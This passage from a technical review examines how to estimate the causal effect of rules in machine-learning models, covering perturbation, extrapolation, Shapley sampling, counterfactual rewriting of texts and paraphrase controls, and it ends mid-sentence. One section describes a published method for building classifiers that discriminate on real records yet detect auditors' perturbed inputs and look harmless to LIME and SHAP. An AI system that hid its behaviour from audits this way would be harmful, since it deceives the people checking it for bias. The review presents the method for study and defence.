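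Hooker and Mentch judge the rankings by the formula that generated the outcomes, but a rule's effect is a property of the model. The forest does respond to x₂ in the empty corners, so a test that finds an effect there correctly describes the forest. The effect is not the same on ordinary inputs, where x₂ makes little difference.

This distinction also affects their proposed remedies. One is to remove or permute a feature, train a new model, and measure how much accuracy falls. That avoids extrapolation, but it measures how well the learning algorithm can predict without the feature, and the new model may use other features that carry the same information. On hourly data about bicycle rentals, temperature looked important when they permuted it in an existing forest but quite unimportant when they retrained the forest after permuting it. Both results could be right, because they measure different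 things. An investigator with a black box usually can't retrain it and wants to know what this particular model does.

Another remedy is to draw the feature's new value from cases that are otherwise similar to the row. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes several restricted designs of this general kind and reports that they reduce or eliminate extrapolation. These designs keep the features realistic, but they also change the question being answered, as the dispute over conditional sampling shows.

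Edits to text can create unfamiliar inputs more directly. Researchers often remove a word by replacing it with a mask token, which is a placeholder symbol, or by setting its numerical representation to zeros. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) imagine training a language model to judge the sentiment of single words, then measuring each word's importance by masking it. The mask token never appears in the training data, so the model can't have learned from that data what sentiment to assign to it.

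Suppose models from two training runs both give "awful" a 90% probability of being negative, but one gives the mask 50% and the other gives it 80%. Masking "awful" then shows an effect of 40 percentage points in the first model and 10 in the second, although both give the word the same probability.

Hase and colleagues argue that, with a single trained model, replacing the word undoubtedly caused the change in output. They object to such figures because people expect an explanation to show how the model learned to use a word as evidence, and the figures partly reflect the random weights with which training began. They call such explanations "socially misaligned". This argument shows why a precise estimate can still be useless, and it is better than the usual argument that off-distribution inputs make the cause of the change ambiguous.

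Their remedy is to include masked inputs in training. For every training text, they add a copy that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words and has the same label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets and made the models much more robust to missing words. It is a good option for developers, but it produces a different model. Someone testing a finished black box can instead break the rule's condition with wording that the model is likely to have seen, such as a sentence about delivery from another review.

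### Models altered only away from the data

A developer can exploit unfamiliar inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that discriminate on real data but look harmless on perturbed inputs. LIME fits a simple weighted model to a classifier's outputs on altered copies of an input. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which measure the average change in the output when a feature joins a set of others whose values are already fixed. It must fill in the features outside the set with values from other data.

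Slack and colleagues began with classifiers that used only a sensitive feature. One used race alone to predict the risk that defendants in Florida would reoffend. They then trained a detector to tell real records from perturbed ones and combined it with the discriminatory classifier. The combined model returned the discriminatory prediction if the detector classified a record as real, and otherwise returned a prediction based on a harmless feature.

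The table shows how often the harmless feature replaced the sensitive one at the top of the explanation. The sensitive feature was race in the first two datasets and gender in the third.

| Dataset | Displaced in LIME | Displaced in SHAP | Agreement with the discriminatory classifier on real records (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
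| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The combined models built to fool LIME agreed with the discriminatory classifier on every held-out real record, so LIME's explanations were clearly misleading. The evidence against SHAP is weaker because, on Communities and Crime, the combined model built to fool it disagreed with the discriminatory classifier on a quarter of the real records, so it may actually have relied less on race.

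SHAP was probably harder to fool because its perturbed records are harder to detect. It replaces some values with typical ones from the data, while LIME adds random noise to all of them. If an investigator changes only the race field of a real record, the altered record should be even harder to detect, though the developer could train a detector for that edit too.

Most developers have no reason to build such a model, but any model can accidentally behave differently on inputs outside its data distribution. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, examined this with a function that returned X₁, the first of two features with a correlation of 0.85. They then altered the function by adding five times X₂ to its output outside a region containing an estimated 99.9% of the data. The original and altered functions both had a test error of zero.

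They then calculated Shapley values for 500 data points, drawing the missing feature from its overall distribution. X₁ was always the more important feature for the original function, but X₂ was more important at more than half of the points for the altered function. Altering the function in a region with about one case in a thousand had this effect because the method combined values of X₁ and X₂ that rarely occur together.

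Taufiq and colleagues' method, ManifoldShap, discards these combinations. It sets the chosen features by hand and draws the others as before, but averages only over inputs in the region where real data lie. With this restriction, X₂ came first for about 10% of the points in the altered function.

They also repeated Slack and colleagues' experiment on COMPAS and Communities and Crime, using models that relied on race for real records and on two unrelated columns for other inputs. Unrestricted Shapley values ranked one of the unrelated columns first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most records and never ranked an unrelated column first. The test favoured ManifoldShap because they used the same estimated region to decide where to alter the model and which inputs ManifoldShap would discard, whereas a real investigator wouldn't know where a model's behaviour changes.

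### Breaking or keeping the dependence between features

SHAP can fill in missing features by drawing values from the whole dataset, which gives a marginal average, or only from cases that share the values already fixed, which gives a conditional average. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two averages agree only when the features are independent. Marginal sampling can combine values that never occur together, such as male and pregnant, while conditional sampling avoids this.

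Janzing and colleagues defend marginal sampling because setting one input of an algorithm doesn't change the others. In their example, two inputs always agree, but the model ignores the second. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. Conditional Shapley values credit each input with 0.25 of this difference, while marginal values credit all of it to the first input.

SHAP's creators wanted conditional averages but approximated them with marginal ones, which are much easier to compute. Others then tried to improve SHAP by approximating the conditional averages more accurately. Partly in response, Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal averages were the right choice in the first place.

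Supporters of conditional sampling reply that a model's treatment of impossible inputs is irrelevant and may be arbitrary, as Hooker and Mentch's forests show. But conditional sampling can attribute importance to features the model ignores. In Taufiq and colleagues' experiment, conditional Shapley values ranked X₂ first for more than 30% of the points even for the original function, which ignored X₂. On the COMPAS and crime data, they ranked an unrelated column first more often than race, because Taufiq and colleagues had made those columns correlate with race.

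*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice depends on the application. A rejected loan applicant may want to know which entries the bank's model used, so she shouldn't receive an explanation that credits an entry it ignored. A biologist using a model to look for genes linked to a disease may be glad to hear about a gene the model ignored, if it is closely correlated with one the model used.

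How a rule's condition affects a model is the same kind of question as the applicant's. Conditional sampling would bring back the confounding that made the refund effect look like 0.50, so Janzing and colleagues are right about which quantity to estimate. But their argument doesn't guarantee that we care about the inputs needed to estimate it.

Suppose a hospital's model predicts the risk of a complication, and half the patients are men and half are women who could be pregnant. Changing "pregnant" from no to yes raises the predicted risk by 0.10 for the women and by 0.60 for the men, for whom the model is extrapolating. The average over all patients is 0.35. This is correct for those inputs, but 0.30 of it comes from records of pregnant men, which the hospital will never see. The investigator should restrict Q to the women and report 0.10. The perturbation still breaks the dependence between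 pregnancy and the women's other features, as an experiment should, but only for records that could exist with either value.

ManifoldShap resembles this solution, but it discards inputs separately for each value that it sets. It discards cases with low X₁ when it sets X₂ to a high value, and cases with high X₁ when it sets X₂ to a low value. The remaining cases therefore depend on X₂, so some of the confounding returns. This explains why ManifoldShap ranked X₂ first for 4% of the points even in the original function. If the two inputs always agree, as in Janzing and colleagues' example, only the agreeing cases remain and the method gives the same answer as conditional sampling.

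Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that enlarging the region brings ManifoldShap closer to the causal answer but makes it more sensitive to strange model behaviour away from the data. They also prove that, among methods of this type that resist changes to the model outside the region, theirs uses the distribution closest to the unrestricted one in total variation distance.

An investigator with matched pairs can avoid the confounding by keeping only the contexts in which both versions of the input are realistic. If s and the context always agree, no pairs will remain, so she can't estimate the effect from realistic inputs. She might still change s and the context together, but should then report their combined effect.

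Dropping inputs requires a threshold. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) argue that a threshold is hard to choose and treats every input that passes it alike. They instead score each perturbed image from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembles the original data, then multiply the model's output by this score to reduce the influence of confident predictions on strange images.

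This approach could mislead someone comparing two arms. Suppose the model gives both versions of an input a probability of 0.8, but the versions have scores of 1 and 0.5. Multiplying each probability by its score gives 0.8 and 0.4, a false effect of 0.4. It would be safer to calculate the difference first and then weight the whole pair, perhaps by the lower of its two scores. The weights would change Q, but Q would still be the same for both arms.

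### When one input is calculated from another

Some inputs are calculated from others by a formula. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) studies a network that flags households in SNAP, the main US food-assistance programme, for a review of possible benefit errors. The network has 20 yes/no inputs, ten of which are calculated from the other ten. For example, whether a household has an elderly or disabled member is calculated from two inputs, one recording whether it has an elderly member and the other whether it has a disabled member.

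Strobel and colleagues looked for causes of individual predictions, defining a cause as a minimal set of inputs whose change would reverse the prediction, possibly with some of the other inputs held at their actual values. Their first search used a causal model based on the programme's regulations. After each change, this model recalculates the dependent inputs unless the search holds them fixed. Their second search treated all 20 inputs as independent.

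Ignoring the dependence raised the median number of causes per household profile from 23 to 50. Of the 1,118 causes found this way, 167 (14.9%) were spurious, meaning the prediction no longer reversed once the dependent inputs were recalculated. Only 166 exactly matched a cause from the first search. The other 785 still reversed the prediction but didn't match, perhaps because a smaller change would have been enough. In a separate test on artificial networks, about three quarters of the causes found by ignoring dependence had this fault.

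A search that ignores dependence between inputs might report a spurious cause. Suppose that changing "has an elderly member" from yes to no reverses a prediction only if "has an elderly or disabled member" stays at yes. If nobody in the household is disabled, the second entry must change too, and the prediction may not reverse. The search result is accurate for how the network responds to the edited row, but not for what would happen if the household's circumstances changed.

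The SNAP figures come from only 11 distinct household profiles, and Strobel and colleagues warn that a fuller causal model or a better predictor could change them. Their causal model leaves out deductions and state waivers, for example. They also counted causes rather than measuring average effects, so we can't infer from the 14.9% how far off an estimated effect would be.

The study suggests a practical way to handle dependence between columns. If a formula calculates one column from another, the investigator should edit the original entry and rerun the formula, treating both columns as part of s. If two columns are only correlated, changing one gives her no reason to change the other. For example, when she edits a loan applicant's income, she has to recalculate the debt-to-income ratio but can leave the postcode unchanged. To learn how the model uses the ratio itself, she can edit only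 the ratio, as long as she says that no real applicant could have that record.

### Checking the perturbed inputs

An investigator can train a second classifier to tell perturbed inputs from real ones, and test it on inputs it hasn't seen. Slack and colleagues found that it was not difficult to tell LIME's perturbed records from real ones. But a classifier's success doesn't always mean that the perturbed inputs are faulty. Of the 200 original reviews in the refund example, 40% are angry with a mention, 40% are calm without one, and the other two combinations make up 10% each. After editing, each combination makes up 25%. Given equal numbers of original and edited reviews, a classifier could be right 65% of the time just by guessing "original" for the two common combinations and "edited" for the other two.

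In this case the classifier is detecting that the experiment has separated refunds from anger, as the investigator intended. Calm reviews that mention a refund exist in the original data but are less common. She should worry more about individual inputs that the classifier identifies as perturbed with near certainty, because hardly any real inputs resemble them. She can read these inputs, drop the pairs they belong to, and estimate the effect again. In the hospital example, the estimate would fall from 0.35 to 0.10, which would show that most of the original estimate came from impossible patients.

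The same kind of classifier can help her check the context weights. Suppose she trains it on equal numbers of contexts from her experiment and from the population of interest. If its accuracy on new contexts is a, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 2a − 1, apart from sampling error. An accuracy of 80% implies a distance of at least 0.6, which is large enough to allow the sign reversal in the example with s and z. Low accuracy is less informative, because a better classifier might find differences that this one missed.

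She can also repeat the experiment with several kinds of perturbation, such as deleting the sentence that mentions a refund, replacing it with a sentence from another review, and masking it. If the effects are 0.20, 0.19 and 0.35, she has reason to suspect the mask. But the three methods make the rule's condition false in different ways, so their effects could differ even if every edited review looked natural. Similar effects don't rule out a shared fault either, because the model may extrapolate in the same way when two methods both create impossible inputs, such as pregnant men.

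Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The paper proposes a ten-item checklist for researchers to report the assumptions behind their figures, including the perturbation distribution.

Finally, she should report the effect in each group of contexts along with the group's share of the total. For the model with s and z, this would show the effects of +1 and −1 rather than only their average of −0.6. Readers can also weight the group effects to match their own data. In the variant where a refund mention affects only calm reviews, a shop whose reviews are 90% calm can calculate an effect of 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36. But small groups give imprecise estimates. If she divides 200 reviews into ten equal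 groups, and the variance of the differences is 0.21 as before, each group's effect has a standard error of about 0.10, half the size of the overall effect.

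## When rewriting a text changes more than the rule

Researchers can test a rule about particular words by inserting or deleting those words. This doesn't work for a rule such as "if the review is sarcastic, the model predicts 'negative'", because sarcasm depends on the whole text. Rules about politeness, length or topic have the same problem. Testing them requires rewriting each text, and an experiment may need thousands of rewrites, so researchers usually use a language model.

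A rewrite may fail to change the condition, which usually makes the estimated effect too small. It may also make other changes, such as correcting the spelling, which can bias the estimate in either direction. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) gives an example of both errors. The edit was supposed to reverse a reviewer's opinion of how easy a laptop was to use, but it replaced "easy to use" with "bad laptop". The new text condemns the whole laptop and no longer mentions ease of use.

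### Edits that fail

Suppose a language model makes the refund edits, and afterwards 80% of the reviews in the first arm mention a refund, as do 10% of those in the second. Let m₁ be the mean output when the reviews mention a refund and m₀ the mean when they don't. Then:

First arm = 0.8 × m₁ + 0.2 × m₀

Second arm = 0.1 × m₁ + 0.9 × m₀

Difference = 0.7 × (m₁ − m₀)

The estimate is 0.7 times the true effect, or 0.14 instead of 0.20. If the investigator finds these shares in a sample of the edited reviews, she can divide 0.14 by 0.7 to recover the true effect. She must also divide the standard error by 0.7, so failed edits make the estimate less precise even after she corrects for them.

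This correction assumes that failures are unrelated to the context. In the variant of the refund example, a mention adds 40 points to calm reviews and nothing to angry ones. The language model might add a refund to every angry review but to only 60% of the calm ones, because a refund is harder to fit into a calm review. The overall share is still 80%, but the estimate is now 0.10, and dividing by 0.7 gives only 0.14. If the model had instead succeeded with every calm review and 60% of the angry ones, the corrected estimate would be 0.26. The investigator can avoid both errors by measuring the failure rates and the effect separately for angry and calm reviews, then averaging the two corrected effects.

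Discarding every pair with a failed edit would instead shift the context distribution towards reviews that are easy to edit, so angry reviews would be overrepresented here.

Telling the language model to change as little as possible may prevent off-target changes, but it can also make more rewrites fail. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models to alter an input so that their own prediction would change. On a dataset about people's incomes, an average of 97% of the alterations succeeded when the models could change as much as they liked, and 36% when they had to make the smallest change possible. More capable models were not clearly better at this. Changing one's own prediction is harder than adding a mention of a refund to a review, so the 36% doesn't predict the success rate for other edits. Still, an investigator who asks for minimal rewrites should check how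 many of them worked.

### Rewriting twice

Off-target changes are harder to notice than failures to change the condition, because the investigator knows what the condition is but not what else might have changed. Comparing the rewrites with human ones may not reveal these changes, since people and language models tend to make similar minimal edits, as *LIBERTy* (2026) points out.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to cancel off-target changes without listing them. The paper studies reward models, which score a language model's responses to prompts. Developers use these scores to train language models, so they want to know whether a reward model responds to an attribute such as length or sentiment. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos when rewriting texts, even when they told it to change only the attribute.

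They compare three estimators. The naive estimator makes no edits and subtracts the mean score of texts without the attribute from the mean score of texts with it. The single-rewrite estimator rewrites each text so that it gains or loses the attribute, then compares the rewrite with the original. The double-rewrite estimator, which is RATE itself, rewrites the rewrite to restore the original attribute and compares the two rewritten versions:

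Text that had the attribute: score after two rewrites − score after one

Text that lacked the attribute: score after one rewrite − score after two

The estimate is the average of these differences over all the texts.

An invented example shows why this can help. Suppose the attribute has no effect on the score, typos lower it by 2 points, and the rewriter always fixes typos. Of 200 texts, 100 have the attribute, and 50 of those contain typos. The 100 texts without the attribute contain no typos.

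| Texts | Original score | After one rewrite | After two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with the attribute and typos | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 with the attribute and no typos | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 without the attribute or typos | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The naive estimate is 9 − 10 = −1. The single-rewrite estimate is −2 for the first 50 texts and 0 for the other 150, which averages −0.5. The double-rewrite estimate is 0, the correct answer, because both versions it compares are free of typos.

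Reber and colleagues prove that double rewriting is unbiased under two assumptions. They assume that the features a rewrite may disturb, such as spelling, end up with the same distribution whichever way the rewriter changes the attribute. They also assume that those features add to the score without interacting with the attribute. The score is then a sum A + B, where A depends on the attribute and on whatever the rewriter leaves alone, and B depends on the features it disturbs. For a text that had the attribute:

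Difference = (A with the attribute + B after two rewrites) − (A without it + B after one)

B has the same mean after one rewrite as after two, so on average only the difference in A remains. Because B doesn't interact with the attribute, that difference is also the attribute's effect in the original text, which still has its typos.

### When the errors don't cancel

The second assumption matters when the attribute has a different effect in the texts that the rewriter tidies. Suppose the attribute adds 3 points in texts with typos and nothing in the others. The first 50 texts now score 11 before rewriting, and the true average effect over all 200 is 0.75. The naive estimate is 0.5 and the single-rewrite estimate is 0.25. Double rewriting still gives 0, the furthest of the three from the true effect, because neither of the versions it compares contains typos. It correctly measures the attribute's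 effect in tidy texts, but this changes the context distribution. The change may not matter if the reward model will mostly score tidy texts.

The first assumption is stronger than it sounds, because the proof treats every rewrite as a fresh draw of the disturbed features, whatever they were before. If the rewriter fixes each text's typos only half the time, the first 50 texts in the original example have a mean score of 9 after one rewrite and 9.5 after two. Double rewriting then gives an effect of +0.125, while single rewriting would give −0.25. The double-rewrite estimate is closer to the truth but has the opposite sign. An investigator can check for such drift by rewriting some texts four times. The second and fourth versions should both have the text's original attribute, so their scores should be about equal if the rewriter had finished tidying by the second.

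Some off-target changes depend on the direction of the edit, and more rewrites will not remove them. In one example from Reber and colleagues, a response with a positive tone lists what a degree in criminal justice is "able to" prepare a student for. To make the tone negative, GPT-4o changed "able to" to "unable to", and the reward model's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite changed the claim back, and the score rose to 0.109. Double rewriting attributes the whole difference between the two rewrites to sentiment, but the first could easily have scored lower because its list no longer answered the question.

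The attribute may also make no sense for some texts. The rewriter turned a neutral question about how to fold clothes into a negative one about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". Reber and colleagues read samples of the rewrites to catch such cases and used only datasets in which the attribute was consistently well defined. They admit that judging the quality of a rewrite is subjective.

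### Tests of double rewriting

To test the method where they expected no effect, Reber and colleagues asked whether starting with a vowel changes a film review's score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. As they misspelled more words, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. In one review with typos in 30% of its words, the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when GPT-4o changed the first word, and stayed at −5.6 when it changed the opening back.

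Another review began "My girlfriend". GPT-4o changed this to "An ex-girlfriend" to make the review start with a vowel, then to "My ex-girlfriend" to undo that. RATE compares these two rewrites. Both say "ex-girlfriend", so the added "ex-" can't bias the difference between them unless its effect depends on whether the review starts with a vowel.

In a second experiment, they measured the effect of review length on a sentiment classifier, which they expected to be near zero. They selected about 9,000 film reviews, strengthening the correlation between length and positive sentiment until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate rose sharply as the correlation grew. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly downwards. The second rewrite made little difference here, perhaps because shortening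 or lengthening a review doesn't systematically change its sentiment.

These tests provide little evidence about failed edits. If GPT-4o had never managed to change the length of a review, the rewriting methods would still have given the correct effect of zero. A third experiment used helpfulness, an attribute that should raise the score of a general reward model. As helpfulness became more strongly correlated with complexity in the data, the naive estimate grew and the double-rewrite estimate stayed roughly constant. A good estimator should stay constant in this test, but so would one that always returned half the true effect.

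### Length bias in reward models

When Reber and colleagues applied their double-rewrite method to several leading reward models, the estimated effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than the naive estimates, while the effect of sentiment was larger. They suggest that the bias many researchers see in reward models towards long responses, regardless of quality, may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. The developers of one model, NCSOFT, tried to remove several biases, including a preference for length, from an earlier model, FsfairX. The double-rewrite estimates suggest that they reduced the length bias less than the naive estimates imply, partly because FsfairX had less of it to begin with, and that they may have made the model penalise complexity.

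One of the rewritten texts shows how a naive or single-rewrite estimate can exaggerate the effect of length. The original is a short, uncapitalized answer about the history of video game controls, and it scored 0.117. GPT-4o lengthened the answer but also tidied it up, and the score rose to 0.155. When GPT-4o shortened it again, the score fell only to 0.147. The single-rewrite estimate for this text is 0.038 and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.007, so most of the gain seems to have come from the tidying.

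In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used the same double-rewrite procedure and still found a preference for length. They tested four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges, counting how often each preferred the version with more of a given feature. The models preferred the more verbose version 60.1% of the time and the version with more structure, such as a numbered list, 89.5% of the time. A model indifferent to length would choose the verbose version about half the time, so 60.1% is a modest bias. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only 100 questions. For a single model, the 95% interval would run from about 50% to 70%, and testing several models on the same questions narrows it only partly.

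Bharadwaj and colleagues' results don't necessarily contradict RATE's, because the two studies used different models and different ways of making a response longer. In one of their examples, a sentence about the benefits of exercise grows to include jogging for 30 minutes a day and reductions in cortisol. The longer version has more information and more jargon, and a model might respond to either. Double rewriting can't separate these from length, because the rewriter adds them when it lengthens a text and removes them when it shortens it. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make a text longer and "change *nothing* else", which is impossible to do exactly. The investigator has to decide whether to lengthen texts with repetition, examples or extra facts, and report the effect of that choice.

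Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked people to judge the same pairs. The reward models disagreed with the majority of people on about 15% of the pairs that differed in structure, but on more than half of those that differed in vagueness or jargon. A reward model that responds strongly to numbered lists may therefore be predicting human preferences correctly.

### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

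Double rewriting puts both arms through the rewriter. Another approach keeps the original text in one arm and estimates how much a harmless edit would have changed the output. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues argue that every edit to a text is a "compound treatment", because it changes both the variable of interest and the words that express it. An investigator who changes a patient from male to female could swap pronouns, change a name or add the word "female", and a model may respond to the choice of words as well as to the patient's gender.

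Yang and colleagues tested this on 919 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after removing those in which gender was clinically relevant. Swapping the patient's gender changed the answer of a model with 8 billion parameters in 14.9% of cases. They then had another language model paraphrase one sentence of each question, changing about the same share of its tokens (words or parts of words). The paraphrases changed the answer in 14.1% of cases, and the difference of 0.8 points could easily be chance. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). The raw rate of 14.9% is therefore a large overestimate of the smaller model's sensitivity to gender, but the larger model seems to respond to gender a little.

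The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit it is compared with. As Yang and colleagues raised the share of tokens they paraphrased in medical cases from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers to a question about managing the problem at home rose from 6% to 14%. A mismatch in size would make a large edit look influential compared with a small paraphrase, or hide the effect of a small edit compared with a large one.

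They applied this control to MedPerturb, a dataset of 100 medical cases with edits to the patient's gender and style of writing. Two Llama models answered three yes/no questions about each case, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. After correction for multiple testing, 5 of 120 tests showed a significantly larger change than the paraphrases produced. All five involved the smaller model and "colorful" language, with exclamations and words like "really". These results should be treated with some caution because it was difficult to match the paraphrases to such extensive rewrites. Of the 196 paraphrases that had to change more than a fifth of the tokens, 153 changed too few.

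Randomness in the models' answers doesn't explain most of the remaining changes. Yang and colleagues also compared each edit with repeated queries of the unedited case, and the answers differed by more than chance in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model. Only 2 of those 14 also exceeded the paraphrase control on at least one measure, so in most cases the models responded to the edit no more than they would have to other wording.

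### Measures that ignore direction

Yang and colleagues measured these changes in several ways. The flip rate is the share of answers that change. Mutual information and the phi coefficient measure how closely the answers after an edit match those before it. All three use only the model's final answers. Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergence measure how far the probabilities of the possible answers have moved, so they can detect a shift even when the final answer stays the same. A regression estimates the average size and direction of the shift.

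These measures differ clearly on a dataset of biographies of professors and nurses. Yang and colleagues swapped the gender of each person and asked a language model which profession the person had. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on a larger and a smaller set of biographies. Except for the regression, each figure is the value for the gender swap minus the value for a matched paraphrase.

| Measure | 4,472 biographies | p | 1,724 biographies | p |
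|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | +0.006 | < 0.001 | +0.003 | 0.093 |
| Mutual information | −0.045 | < 0.001 | −0.022 | 0.078 |
| Phi coefficient | −0.012 | < 0.001 | −0.006 | 0.078 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | +0.004 | < 0.001 | +0.004 | < 0.001 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | +0.022 | < 0.001 | +0.022 | < 0.001 |
| Regression (log-odds of "professor") | −0.524 | < 0.001 | −0.551 | < 0.001 |

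On the smaller set, the measures based on final answers no longer detect an effect. In the regression, making a biography female lowers the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit, and the result is nearly the same for a larger model. A shift of this size would lower a probability of 0.50 to about 0.38. The bias is real and consistent, but the model's log-odds typically vary by 15 to 20 units between biographies, so few are close enough to the boundary for the bias to change the answer.

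Regression and the two divergences need the model's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. With only the model's answers, the investigator would need a large sample to find a bias like this one.

### What a paraphrase can subtract

The 0.8-point difference between 14.9% and 14.1% does not measure how much gender contributes to the flip rate, because changes in wording and changes in gender can push an answer in opposite directions. Suppose every change of wording shifts a model's log-odds by a random amount, normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that changing a patient from male to female adds another 0.5. The average size of the shift, ignoring direction, is then 0.80 for paraphrases and 0.90 for gender swaps. Subtracting gives 0.10, a fifth of the real effect. If the investigator keeps the sign of each change, the random effects of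 wording cancel out over many texts, and the averages are 0 for paraphrases and 0.5 for gender swaps.

Paraphrases are most useful for estimating an average causal effect when rewording shifts the output consistently in one direction. Yang and colleagues found such shifts when they repeated a study of racial bias in pain treatment with GPT-2 Large, an old language model. Rewording a case significantly changed the average probability of refusing treatment in all 28 of their comparisons, before any correction for multiple testing. If an investigator's edits cause the same shift, she can remove it by subtracting the mean change under paraphrasing from the mean change under her edits.

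Comparing against a paraphrase can't remove an off-target change that comes with the rule's condition. If adding "I demanded a refund" also makes a review angrier, a neutral rewording of the rest of the review won't add the same anger. The investigator would need a control that adds anger without mentioning a refund, such as "I demanded an answer", though this also changes how she breaks the rule's condition.

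The paraphrase control can also subtract too much, because any rewording of a medical case may change its meaning. A paraphrase that makes a symptom sound more severe, for example, should change the answer. Yang and colleagues recognise that this makes their tests conservative. They describe a non-significant result as a failure to distinguish an edit from a paraphrase, which doesn't prove that the edit had no effect.

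That caution applies especially to their results on DiscrimEval, a set of decisions about people whose race, gender and age vary. With the larger Llama model, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a favourable decision by an average of 1.00 across 70 scenarios. None of the 14 demographic differences they tested passed the comparison with paraphrases. But these tests used only the measures that ignore direction, so they could miss a consistent shift if paraphrases caused equally large shifts both up and down. Comparing the average signed change under each kind of edit would have been a better test of whether the model treats the groups differently.

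### Adjusting for the rest of the text

An investigator who can't prevent off-target changes might measure them and adjust for them. Lin and colleagues developed a way to do this for existing texts and readers' reactions, but the same calculations could apply to a model's outputs on rewritten texts. The adjustment uses a numerical description of the rest of the text, which always leaves something out. If the missing information affects the output and is correlated with the attribute, the estimate has omitted-variable bias. In the refund example, adjusting for a review's length but not its anger could leave the estimate at 0.50 instead of 0.20.

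Lin and colleagues limit this bias with two quantities. Fidelity is the mean squared error when a model predicts the output from the attribute and the description. Overlap is the mean squared weight, where each text's weight is 1 divided by the probability, given its description, that it would have the attribute value it actually has. Smaller values are better for both. The bias can't exceed:

√(fidelity × overlap) × C_Y × C_D

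C_Y describes how much the omitted information would improve the predictions of the output, and C_D describes how much it would change the weights. The investigator has to choose both values because she hasn't measured the omitted information.

We can calculate all of this for the original 200 refund reviews, because the table at the start of the example gives the missing information. The last column is Lin and colleagues' robustness value, the estimate divided by √(fidelity × overlap). When C_Y × C_D reaches this value, the possible bias is large enough to cancel the estimate.

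| What the description records | Fidelity | Overlap | Estimated effect | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.165 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Whether the review is angry | 0.125 | 6.25 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Recording anger improves the predictions but worsens the overlap, because few angry reviews omit refunds and few calm ones mention them. It removes 24% of the squared prediction error and raises the mean squared weight by 56%. C_Y and C_D are the square roots of these proportions, so their product is 0.37. The largest possible bias is 0.81 × 0.37 = 0.30, which equals the error in the first estimate.

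The robustness value is higher for the wrong estimate than for the right one. This value indicates how safely an investigator can conclude that an effect is positive or negative, and the wrong estimate does have the correct sign. But confounding that inflates an estimate also inflates its robustness value, so the investigator shouldn't choose a description just because it gives the highest value.

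In Lin and colleagues' experiments, high robustness values tended to accompany accurate estimates. They took Amazon reviews and generated artificial counts of "helpful" votes from ten features of the wording, such as the presence of internet slang. They estimated each feature's effect while adjusting for two to nine of the others. As they adjusted for more features, fidelity improved, overlap worsened, the robustness value rose and the estimates approached the true effects.

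A harder test used Reddit posts by people taking the weight-loss drugs semaglutide or tirzepatide, and compared the estimates with a clinical trial's result. Lin and colleagues tried many descriptions of the posts, from counts of words in certain categories to language-model embeddings. The closest estimate came from using a language model to score each post, in context, on a short list of categories. But every 95% interval included both the trial's result and zero, so the experiment can't establish which description is best.

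A difficulty peculiar to text is that a detailed description, such as an embedding, can reveal the attribute itself, for example by encoding the drug's name. Almost no posts with similar descriptions then differ in the attribute. The MPNet embedding had by far the worst overlap of all the descriptions. Compressing it to 200 numbers improved the overlap with little loss of fidelity and moved the estimate inside the trial's confidence interval.

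Rewritten texts can have the same problem. If a language model puts an exclamation mark in every review it makes sarcastic and in none of the others, the sarcastic and sincere reviews have no overlap on exclamation marks, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of sarcasm from that of the punctuation. The investigator would have to produce some sarcastic reviews without exclamation marks, or add exclamation marks to some of the sincere ones.

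## Tests in which the true effect is known

When a researcher rewrites a review to mention a refund, she can measure how much the model's output changes, but not how much of that change the mention caused. To check her estimate of the mention's effect, she would need a counterfactual, a version of the review that differs from the original only in the mention. If she had one, she could measure the effect directly instead of estimating it.

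Researchers can get round this problem by generating the inputs themselves, which lets them produce an exact counterfactual for each, by paying people to write counterfactuals, or by planting a rule in a model and checking whether a method finds it. A method may do well on one kind of test and badly on another, because detecting that a rule exists, recovering its exact conditions and measuring its effect are different tasks.

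### Generated images

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, measured how concepts such as "contains a car" affect image classifiers. They define the Causal Concept Effect as:

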